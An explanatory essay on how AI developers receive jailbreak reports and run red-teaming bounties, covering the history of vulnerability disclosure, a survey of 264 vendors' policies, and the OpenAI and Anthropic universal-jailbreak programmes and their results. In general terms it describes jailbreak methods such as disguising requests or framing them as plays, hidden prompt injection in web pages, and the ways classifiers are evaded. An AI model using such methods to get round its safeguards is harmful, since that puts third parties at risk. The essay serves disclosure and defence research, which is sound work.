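# How AI developers respond to jailbreak reports, and how they deal with outside red-teamers

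## What a jailbreak report is, and how software flaws came to be reported

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that its safeguards fail. Safeguards are meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, and include training it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring for misuse. Many of the filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any they classify as harmful. Red-teamers are people who attack a system in good faith to find its weaknesses. A jailbreak report is a message from a red-teamer to the developer (the company that trains or ships the model) explaining what worked.

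As a harmless example, suppose a school buys a chatbot tutor that should give hints but not final answers. Its safeguards are the training that makes it withhold answers and a classifier that catches complete solutions before they reach the pupil. A pupil who gets the full solution anyway, by presenting the exercise as a scene from a play, has found a jailbreak. A trick that works for only one long-division problem matters little, but one that works for nearly anything on the syllabus is a universal jailbreak, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, define as one that consistently breaks through safeguards across a wide variety of harmful queries.

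Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking, but it is a different attack. Instructions placed in content that the model reads make it act against its user's interests. For example, someone might ask an assistant to summarise a page of soup recipes that contains text, invisible to human visitors, instructing any AI to praise one brand of saucepan. The summary then includes an advertisement, which misleads a user who did nothing wrong.

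Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes jailbreaks to readers from computer security as the AI equivalent of exploiting a software vulnerability. The comparison is roughly right, and it explains why so many proposals for handling jailbreaks borrow from software, where companies have had almost forty years to work out how to handle flaws reported by outsiders.

### How software got its rules

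In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that infected several thousand computers. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), now part of Carnegie Mellon University, started the same year in response, according to Gray Hat Hacking's *CERT’s Current Process*. Since then it has taken reports from people who find flaws, brought in the companies whose products are affected, and published advisories.

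People took much longer to agree on what a finder could publish, and when. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* traces the modern dispute to Zardoz, a closed mailing list of 1989 whose members argued over whether to post full details of a bug or only hints, since the list might leak. In 2000 a researcher who called himself Rain Forest Puppy wrote a policy that gave companies five working days to reply to a report. They did not have to fix anything in that time, but if they didn't reply, the policy encouraged the finder to go public. He wrote it partly because companies kept complaining that nobody had given them a chance.

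Some companies and agencies took legal action over talks about flaws in their systems. In 2005 Cisco had Mike Lynn's slides on a flaw in its routers cut out of the printed materials of the Black Hat security conference, then took legal action against him and the organisers. Three years later the Massachusetts transit authority won a restraining order against three MIT students days before they were due to talk about weaknesses in its subway tickets. The students' slides became public anyway because the authority had attached them to its complaint. The worry that publishing flaws could help attackers did have some basis. David Litchfield showed working attack code for a database server at Black Hat in 2002, and later realised that it might have served as a template for the Slammer worm, which infected 75,000 users in minutes.

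The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, called an embargo. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes a version in which the finder and the company negotiate the date, sometimes through a third party.

It matters a good deal who decides when a flaw is made public. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in any company's software, explained that its researchers had for over a decade let the software's maker choose the date. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore switched to publishing the details 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. If users get the fix in time, the team waits until 30 days after the fix to publish, and a company that commits to shipping a fix within two weeks after the deadline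 gets that extra time. By July 2025 companies had fixed 95.5 per cent of 2,131 such flaws under deadline. These are the team's own numbers, and a lone researcher without Google's name may not do as well, but they are strong evidence that software companies could have moved faster before.

Finders and companies also needed a way to know that they were talking about the same flaw. Mann and Christey (1999) had this problem at the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, when they were trying to use several vulnerability databases at once. In *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, they proposed a common list. The list, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), launched publicly in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. A CVE number is a public identifier for one flaw. An administrator can look it up and check whether the software on a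 server has the patch.

Companies were slow to start paying for reports of software flaws. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within its scope, meaning the kinds of flaw it accepts. Netscape ran the first notable one in 1995, offering cash and merchandise for bugs in its new browser, according to Fisher (2021), *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*. In 2009, three well-known researchers announced "No More Free Bugs" at a conference. The usual prize stayed at about $500 until 2010. Then Google offered up to $1,337 (hacker spelling for "leet", or elite), Mozilla offered $3,000, and Google raised its offer to $31,337, according to Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs*.

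Disclosure does not run smoothly in 2026. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports his argument that AI tools have undone the 90-day norm, because a finder can no longer assume that nobody else knows about the flaw. He offers a handful of examples and no survey. But *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), written by a coordinator for large software projects with a 90-day maximum embargo, also describes processes "bursting at the seams" because of the number of reports. Google Project Zero has kept its deadline. Its *Reporting Transparency* for 2026 lists fix times ranging from the same day, for a bug in the font library FreeType, to 101 days, for one in a graphics product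 from Imagination.

### Where a jailbreak fits badly

A company that receives a bug report starts by trying to reproduce the fault. With ordinary software, the same input to the same version usually gives the same result. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so a prompt that worked for the finder may fail for the company. Staff on Google's bounty programme had this problem in their first year of taking AI reports. They wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that when a reported prompt does nothing, they cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or "it just happens about once every hundred times".

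Someone checking a jailbreak report can easily miss an attack that works only rarely. If an attack succeeds once in a hundred tries on average, and each try is independent, someone who tries it 20 times has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing it work. It takes about 300 tries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once, and an attacker with a script can make that many quickly.

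The model being tested may also change. Google found that closely related models respond differently to the same input, and that a problem may vanish and come back as the company retunes the model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve systems for reporting AI flaws, reports that developers say they need to know the model, its version, the finder's location and how the finder reached it, since one model may be available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most of the forms used by these systems ask only for the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box.

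When staff reproduce a software bug, a programmer can look for the faulty line of code. A reproduced jailbreak can't be traced to a line this way, because a trained model is a very large set of numbers. CVE policy counts something as a vulnerability only if it breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. These guarantees mean, roughly, that secrets stay secret, nobody tampers with the data, and the system keeps running. The pupil who talks the AI tutor into solving an equation has broken none of them. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, by the chip company NVIDIA, argues that a jailbroken model is applying its parameters as trained, and that the failure belongs to the application around it, which should have caught the request.

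That argument suits a firm that downloads someone else's model and builds a product on it. It is weaker for a developer that runs the model, the filters and the chatbot, because the fault stays within the same company whichever part it is in. Either way, the jailbreak gets no CVE number. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its policy on assigning these numbers and asks people to report them through other channels. It also generally gives no number to flaws on its own servers, so a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot would probably go without one even if it counted as a vulnerability. Without a number, outsiders can't look up whether a particular jailbreak is known or fixed. Longpre and colleagues use a wider term, "flaw", for conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The tutor's failure easily fits this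 definition.

CERT/CC faced an early form of the problem when it issued a note warning that specially made inputs can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. It was unclear whom to tell. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) points out that the people who defined gradient descent had not put it into any product, and that there was no easy way to find out which products used it.

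A good software patch removes the cause of a flaw. To fix a jailbreak, a developer can train the model to refuse the reported prompt and similar ones, or train a classifier to recognise them. How well this works depends largely on how wide a range of similar prompts the fix covers. The company that trains its tutor to refuse plays may find pupils writing puppet shows instead, because the fix blocked one wording but not the method. Google's staff thought that any given model might have infinitely many jailbreaks, and that fully mitigating them might be infeasible. They also struggled to say when two reports describe the same jailbreak, which is awkward for a bounty that pays whoever reports first.

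Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides have an interest in the matter, since Google was explaining why its bounty excluded jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and would like them to listen more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. This reflects poorly on the fixes in those two models. It also suggests that the other two were harder to break, and if so, the number of jailbreaks that can be found depends at least partly on how much work a developer puts in.

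The developer could always make the fix broader, but it would then block more harmless requests. An overly cautious classifier would treat a teacher who wants a full worked solution for marking homework the same as a pupil asking for one. To use invented figures, if a service handles ten million harmless requests a day, a filter that wrongly stops one in a thousand would block ten thousand of them daily. A patch for a memory error rarely affects honest users in a way they would notice. How broad to make a jailbreak fix is therefore partly a product decision, and the security team may not be the one that makes it.

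CERT/CC observes that companies that run software on their own servers can often get a fix to most customers quickly, because customers don't have to install it. Developers of hosted AI models have the same advantage, which removes part of the reason for long embargoes. Developers lack this advantage with models whose files anyone can download, since they cannot recall the copies.

A jailbreak that works on one developer's model may also work on a competitor's. Software flaws can be shared in the same way. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the internet's address system that affected many companies, and sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters to plan patches that several companies released on the same day. Details still leaked soon afterwards. The 2025 paper *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* says that AI failures, too, may carry over from one model to another and need several parties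 to mitigate them. But Longpre and colleagues found that anyone who discovers such a jailbreak has to tell each developer separately, because recipients do not pass reports on by default. The reporting forms they compared had between 7 and 53 fields.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee concluded in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine learning needs its own disclosure process, alongside the one for software.

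### Who gets hurt

Software security developed to protect companies from intruders who copy their files or take down their services, and to protect customers from people who read their email or empty their accounts. Prompt injection harms the customer, who might ask for a recipe summary and get an advertisement or, in a worse case, lose private data.

The person who jailbreaks a model is usually the developer's own customer, and his account is not at risk. Google's staff noted that jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes the impact on users hard to assess. But a jailbreak may also lead to harm later to someone else, such as the target of a fraud or an attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can design explosives and plan attacks. The people at risk there may never have used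 a chatbot. They have no contract or account with the developer and are in no position to file a report.

When a jailbreak becomes public, the developer loses mostly reputation, though it may also face legal claims if someone traces an injury to its model. That loss depends on who finds out, unlike the injury to the third party. A company that ranks reports by the damage to itself and its customers could put a universal jailbreak below a minor leak of account data without breaking its own rules.

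Developers have fixed some jailbreaks within days of hearing about them. They have paid for others under a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids the finder from sharing the result, and have left some reports unanswered. Which reports do developers act on, and why?

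## What developers' reporting policies cover

Someone who wants to report a jailbreak to the developer would normally start with the company's published disclosure policy, which covers what outsiders may report, how to report it, and what protection they get. Three researchers at the University of Edinburgh looked for such policies at 264 companies. They found nothing at 96 of them, not even an email address for security reports.

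### A survey of 264 companies

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, took the companies they studied from lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They call these companies "vendors", meaning companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. The term covers both large developers such as OpenAI and Google and makers of chatbot apps, coding assistants and data-science tools. It excludes businesses that have only put a chatbot on their website. The results here come from the January 2026 revision, prepared for that year's USENIX Security conference.

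The team searched the small text files in which websites list their security contacts, the platforms that run bounties for companies (HackerOne and Bugcrowd are the best known), and the web. They found 168 policies, 48 of which mentioned AI flaws. They divided the AI-related text of those 48 into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check that the sorting didn't depend on who did it, two researchers coded the same 100 passages separately. Their agreement was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and one author then coded the rest. In archived copies of the policies, the team found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and 2025. In the earliest, from December 2018, the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty.

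Of the 264 vendors, 36 per cent had no reporting channel, 40 per cent ran a bug bounty, and 16 per cent accepted reports under published rules but paid nothing. The other 21 gave only a contact address. Just 18 per cent of the 264 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that supply models, 48 per cent mentioned AI flaws and only 8 per cent lacked a channel. Policies that mention AI also tend to be better in other ways. Of the 48 that did, 65 per cent committed to response times, compared with 31 per cent of the other 120.

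Piao and colleagues sort all 264 vendors into three groups. They call 103 vendors (39 per cent) "restrictive", but only seven of these have a policy that excludes AI reports. The other 96 have no reporting channel at all. Another 115 vendors (44 per cent) are "silent", meaning that their policies don't mention AI. A silent vendor may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched a prompt injection flaw even though its policy doesn't mention AI.

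The remaining 46 vendors (17 per cent) are classed as "proactive" because they explain their rules on AI flaws, though a vendor can do this and still accept very few of those flaws. The group includes Google and Meta, whose bounties don't pay for jailbreaks, and eight companies, including OpenAI, that send AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel.

The researchers also counted which AI flaws the policies accept reports of. The percentages in this table are shares of the policies' mentions of flaws, not of the 264 vendors.

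| Type of flaw | Mentions | In scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident false answers) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The paper's text gives slightly different percentages for harmful output and hallucination in places, so the counts are safer to use. It found only 11 mentions of jailbreaks, so at least 253 of the 264 vendors have no public rule that names them. Three vendors, about 1 per cent of the sample, accept jailbreak reports.

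Developers are most willing to accept reports of conventional security failures, such as one customer gaining access to another's data. They also welcome reports of model extraction, probably because the models are their own property.

To see whether the policies match what goes wrong in practice, the team compared them with 320 incidents involving these vendors from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 per cent of the incidents and misinformation 15 per cent, but only 5 per cent of the 264 vendors accept reports about such content problems. The team also compared the policies with 260 academic papers on AI security, which matched them much more closely because both concentrate on technical attacks. The policies addressed AI later, however, with about 70 per cent of their AI mentions dating from 2023 and 2024, against 46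 per cent of the papers and 45 per cent of the incidents.

This comparison is loose, as Piao and colleagues acknowledge. The incident database relies heavily on press reports, and the press is more likely to cover misinformation than a flaw that a company quietly fixed. Papers from security conferences, meanwhile, are naturally about security. Many of the content incidents also had nothing to do with jailbreaks, because a chatbot can produce a false or bigoted answer without anyone attacking it. The study also couldn't see private programmes or whether staff handle reports as the policies promise.

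### What the largest developers exclude

OpenAI's main security bounty, run on Bugcrowd, doesn't pay for jailbreaks, for getting a model to explain how to do "bad things", or for getting it to write malicious code. OpenAI says model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. The section on model issues opens and closes with the same warning in capitals to stop, read and not skim, which suggests that many people had been sending jailbreaks anyway. OpenAI asks people to report model issues through a separate feedback form, and its safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for researchers who follow its rules, covers work on these issues. Its newer *Safety Bug Bounty*, which is mostly about AI agents, also excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks in a small programme on biological risks, and Anthropic's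 *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal ones.

Google set up a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the top reward goes to attacks that alter a victim's account or data in a flagship product. Google excludes jailbreaks and other "content-related issues" because it doesn't think a bounty is the right format for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote another of Google's reasons, that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

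Google wants people to report jailbreaks through the feedback functions in its products and to include the model, the context and other technical details. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but they got no acknowledgement and could not follow what happened next. They could also file a legal complaint explaining why the content was unlawful in their country, despite a warning on the form that Google may take no action. Neither route let them describe the method behind the answer, so someone who had found a universal jailbreak could report many bad answers without telling Google how to produce them.

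Google lets finders publish but asks for reasonable notice first. Its bounty staff like to say that "we buy bugs, not silence". In late 2024 Google also planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to work out how to rate them and spot duplicates. A year later, the new programme still excluded jailbreaks.

Meta asks for reports that show "integral privacy or security issues" with its language models, such as a way to extract training data. Its scope rules as of April 2026 don't use the word "jailbreak", but a jailbreak that only produces harmful text doesn't seem to qualify. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) already described the same limit. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, also lists Meta's programme as restricted to privacy and security in its comparison, *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities*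 (2025).

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, pays up to $20,000 for a critical security flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its bounty rules as putting "model issues" out of scope, and its security contact file of February 2026 lists its AI safety team's email address for jailbreaks and prompt injection. The company promises on xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, "We take every report seriously", but Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply when he emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety team's address.

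### Do the reasons hold up?

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons vendors give for excluding AI flaws of all kinds. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven cited expected model behaviour, five said the flaws are hard to reproduce, and four considered the risk low. Only two, including OpenAI, said they can't patch the problem.

A company that trained its model to refuse certain requests has little excuse for dismissing a jailbreak report as expected behaviour, though a travel site that rents the model can reasonably do so.

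Impact is harder to judge. SpaceXAI's general bounty rules exclude flaws that don't affect its users or employees. Like Google's point about the user's own session, this leaves out third parties who might get hurt. Google (2023) had a better test in its earlier criteria, which excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were "already possible with other tools", such as getting an answer that is already available online. By that test, only the few jailbreaks that give an attacker real new help matter much. But somebody has to read a report to know whether it describes one of those few, and a rule that excludes every jailbreak doesn't require the bounty team to do so.

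The complaint about reproducibility has a technical basis, as Google's staff found when they tried to check reports. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires that a flaw work at least half the time, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum essay. The essay objects that a terrorist group would need only one success. A developer could instead run the prompt a few hundred times and record how often it works. A low rate would then lower the flaw's severity rating, which would also depend on how much harm one success could do, but it wouldn't by itself be a reason to reject the report.

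People who report a jailbreak are usually asking the developer to block the method they reported, which is a much smaller task than making a model nobody can jailbreak. Google may well be right that the larger task will take years and several disciplines, and OpenAI is right that there is no faulty line of code to correct, but neither point shows that a developer can't block a reported method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim on these grounds, arguing that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

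Their essay gives no figures for how well this works, and blocking one class does nothing about the next. Even so, their reply shows that a single report can be useful before the research is finished. If they are right, a short description of the method with some sample prompts is very useful to a developer, but Google's feedback buttons have no place for either.

Google's own rules further weaken the argument. The Edinburgh researchers took their title from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which distinguish security flaws, where a loophole needs a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". The phrase introduces a programme that rewards people for reporting abuse risks, although the researchers cite it as the kind of reasoning companies use to keep content problems out. Google explains that it often shouldn't disable the feature, and should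 instead add protections that make abuse harder at scale. The company therefore already pays outsiders to report some problems that it expects only to reduce, and it could do the same for jailbreaks.

The practical objections are stronger. Google already has trouble identifying duplicate jailbreaks, and a bounty for every jailbreak would encourage people to submit the same trick in many wordings and argue about each. This is a good reason not to pay for all of them, but it doesn't apply to a reporting channel that pays nothing.

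Reading reports also costs money, even when the company pays no reward. Meta received nearly 10,000 bug reports in 2024 and paid for fewer than 600. AI tools have since made it much easier to write a plausible report. Google's *Expanding Transparency* puts the number of duplicate reports at 15 times the 2023 figure, with the average report three times as long. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty because invalid AI-written submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026).

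Those figures are about software bugs, and an open inbox for jailbreaks could be worse, since anyone with a chat window can produce something that looks like one. A developer worried about volume can limit reports without refusing them all. In the programmes where OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks, they limit the number of reports by asking for universal jailbreaks and choosing who may take part.

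## Paying for universal jailbreaks: OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic began offering money for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, and OpenAI in July 2025. Both now look mainly for jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons. Participants have to apply and then sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

### OpenAI's biology challenge

The first round, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on websites. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry questions. It offered $10,000 to the first team to do this with several prompts, and could pay smaller sums for partial success.

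The winning prompt had to work from a clean chat, a new conversation with no earlier messages that might have prepared the model. With the school's AI tutor, a pupil would have to write one message that made the tutor solve ten exercises chosen by the school, from long division to French grammar. A pupil who needed different prompts, such as a play for the first exercise and a poem for the second, would be competing for the smaller prize. The fixed list gives every contestant the same test, and requiring a single prompt shows whether the method works in general or only on topics where the model is weak.

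The longer the list of questions, the less likely a prompt is to work on all of them. If a prompt works on any given question 80 per cent of the time, and the results are independent, it will work on all five questions in a list 33 per cent of the time, but on all ten in a longer list only 11 per cent of the time. The real chances are probably higher, because a prompt that gets past the safeguards on one question is likely to get past them on a similar one.

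In September 2025, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the ten questions and the prizes but required contestants to succeed "without prompting moderation", which presumably means without triggering OpenAI's checks for harmful content. This makes the test more like a real attack, since an attacker who repeatedly triggers these checks could lose his account. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the ten questions to five, all on biology, and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It also dropped the $10,000 prize for using several prompts.

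On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned this round into a standing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. GPT-5.5 was due to leave the programme on 27 July, leaving GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope. People who find a jailbreak no longer have to wait for the next round, but OpenAI still has to accept them into the programme, and the jailbreak has to work on a model in scope. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes or why it had doubled the reward. Universal jailbreaks may have become harder to find, or too few skilled people may have applied.

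### OpenAI's other bounties

People outside the biology programme can rarely get paid for a jailbreak. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched its public Safety Bug Bounty for flaws that could cause harm but aren't conventional security vulnerabilities. It pays for prompt injection that takes over a user's AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's secrets and ways around account bans. The programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that opens a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Few jailbreaks would qualify if OpenAI is right that they are not discrete bugs.

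The top reward in this programme is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. A few days after the launch, the news site DIGIT counted two rewards averaging $500, compared with 417 rewards in OpenAI's older security bounty. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* later counted six, with a recent average of $250, the minimum. It suggests the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's products are already fairly robust. But OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects, so outsiders can't rule out that it is being stingy.

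OpenAI has raised its rewards for ordinary security flaws more sharply. In March 2025 it lifted the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000, according to OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI*. On 2 November 2026 it added bonuses that can bring the total to about $172,000. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, a flaw worth $100,000 earns 30 per cent more if it is in a new feature, 15 per cent more if the report is good, and a loyalty bonus that works out at another 15 per cent. The total is then $171,925. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* points out that this is OpenAI's worked example and that nobody has received that amount. The base reward for most critical flaws in the main products is at most $30,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

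Another of OpenAI's examples is a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account after one click. Bonuses raise the reward from $6,500 to $51,577, about what OpenAI pays for a universal jailbreak on biological weapons. This suggests that OpenAI takes these jailbreaks about as seriously as a critical security flaw, though rewards don't depend only on harm. A company also has to pay for the researcher's time and may have to outbid other buyers.

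The two programmes differ much more on publication. In its security bounty, OpenAI aims to let finders publish within 90 days of their report, but it has announced no such target for the biology programme.

### Anthropic's first bounty

In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks. It already ran an invite-only bounty for safety problems in its released models, but participants in the new program attacked a safeguard that it had not yet released. This is convenient for a developer because no one can have misused a flaw in an unreleased system.

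The safeguard consisted of two classifiers. One checked what the user asked, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to test the safeguard, and about 183 of them did a meaningful amount of testing. The testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

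To score an answer, Anthropic had a version of its model without safeguards answer the same question, then listed the key facts in its response. A grading model checked how many of those facts the jailbroken answer contained. The answer passed if it scored at least half the unprotected model's average score. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could try once more.

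Participants produced 113 reports in an estimated 4,720 hours of work, and none passed on all ten questions. One report seemed to pass at first, but Anthropic traced its success to a mistake in how the company had installed the classifiers, which let some text through after they had been triggered. Excluding this report is reasonable in a test of the classifiers, though an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) does count jailbreaks of this kind as legitimate vulnerabilities.

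The classifiers in this test were far too strict for everyday use. They refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, and some of their success must have come from this strictness. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but the participants hadn't tested it.

The result also depends on what counts as universal. Nine of the 113 reports passed on more than six of the ten questions. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a field. Those nine could well meet that definition, but Anthropic reported none because it required all ten. It had some reason for caution, since many of the high-scoring answers were long and rambling and scored points without being very useful, and no report matched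 the unprotected model's level of detail on more than five questions.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the goal was a universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps in the protection. Anthropic did pay for partial success, spending $95,000 on a contest that nobody won. It also argues that universal jailbreaks matter most because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker needs detailed answers at all ten steps and has a 60 per cent chance of getting each one, he will succeed about 0.6 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues present a similar calculation and stress that it is only illustrative. The argument is weaker when the attacker needs help with fewer steps. Someone who already knows how to do eight of the ten has a 36 per cent chance of getting the answers he needs for the other two.

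### The public challenge of February 2025

Next, for a week from 3 February, Anthropic let anyone try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by the new classifiers, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. An automatic grader showed them whether an answer had passed. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The results are in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper.

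Almost 14,000 people took part. The 339 who got past the first question spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge between them. For five days nobody passed all eight questions, but four participants had by the end of the week. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, won the $20,000 prize with the only jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Anthropic called another borderline because its finder had to feed the model parts of the last answer. The other two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Most of the successful methods disguised the request or the answer so that the classifiers didn't recognise it. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, including $25,000 to two winners who had not qualified for either prize.

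The grader, a Claude model, made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that the errors changed 0.26 per cent of all results, and it regraded the work of two people who had got stuck on the last question. The errors were too rare to affect the overall result, but participants know this only because Anthropic checked and published the figures.

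All the winners needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Anthropic argues that real attackers would need longer, because they would have no grader showing which answers were right and the company would normally update its classifiers as attacks came in. But real attackers would also have more than a week.

Anthropic also uses the 50 hours to show that its bounty pays well. By then its top reward was $26,000, so a skilled red-teamer who earned it in 50 hours would make $520 an hour. But most participants never win. Averaged over everyone's estimated hours, the first bounty paid about $20 an hour. The public challenge paid less than $6 an hour, because its users spent more than 10,000 hours on it in total.

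### The standing programme

In May 2025, Anthropic invited testers to attack a newer set of classifiers before release, with rewards of up to $25,000. When that round ended, it moved them to a continuing programme on its new model, Claude Opus 4 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). It also began to take reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public sites. This is a partial exception to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that people outside the bounties have no safe way to report a weapons-related jailbreak, but it does little for someone who has found a new jailbreak and kept it private.

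Anthropic's terms of March 2026 offer up to $35,000 and define a universal jailbreak as a general technique that reliably gets forbidden answers "regardless of the input prompt". Hardly any technique would meet that definition literally. In practice, Anthropic tests techniques on a set of harmful biological questions that only accepted participants see, and bases the reward on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its current classifiers, which also lets Anthropic check whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

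Cunningham and colleagues report further rounds of testing, each with eight questions. They call a finding high-risk if at least six answers contain half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Safeguard tested | Queries | High-risk findings | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, at half detail |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, at half detail |
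| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail |

The second and third systems had about half as many high-risk findings per query as the first. The systems are harder to compare on universal jailbreaks because the third system's result uses a stricter standard. An attacker could have got half-detailed answers to all eight questions from that system without appearing in the last column.

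Red-teamers outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though it took a lot of effort and automated tools. The bounty had missed these, so a round without a winner doesn't prove that a safeguard is secure. Anthropic then tested a fourth system for more than 1,700 hours, and again no jailbreak produced fully detailed answers to all eight questions. That system flagged only 0.05 per cent of real traffic and so avoided the first prototype's mass refusals.

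Reports from these programmes lead to fixes. Anthropic can have a language model write many variations of a reported jailbreak and then train a classifier to block them. It tested this on about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty, training on the earlier half and measuring the result on the later half. The share of attacks that got through fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

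This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. But both halves came from the same contest, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than attacks from outsiders would. The fix also blocked more harmless content, with false alarms rising from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent on one set of difficult science questions. Anthropic says such adjustments often take one to ten days, while fixing a fundamental weakness can take weeks or months.

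### What the NDAs forbid

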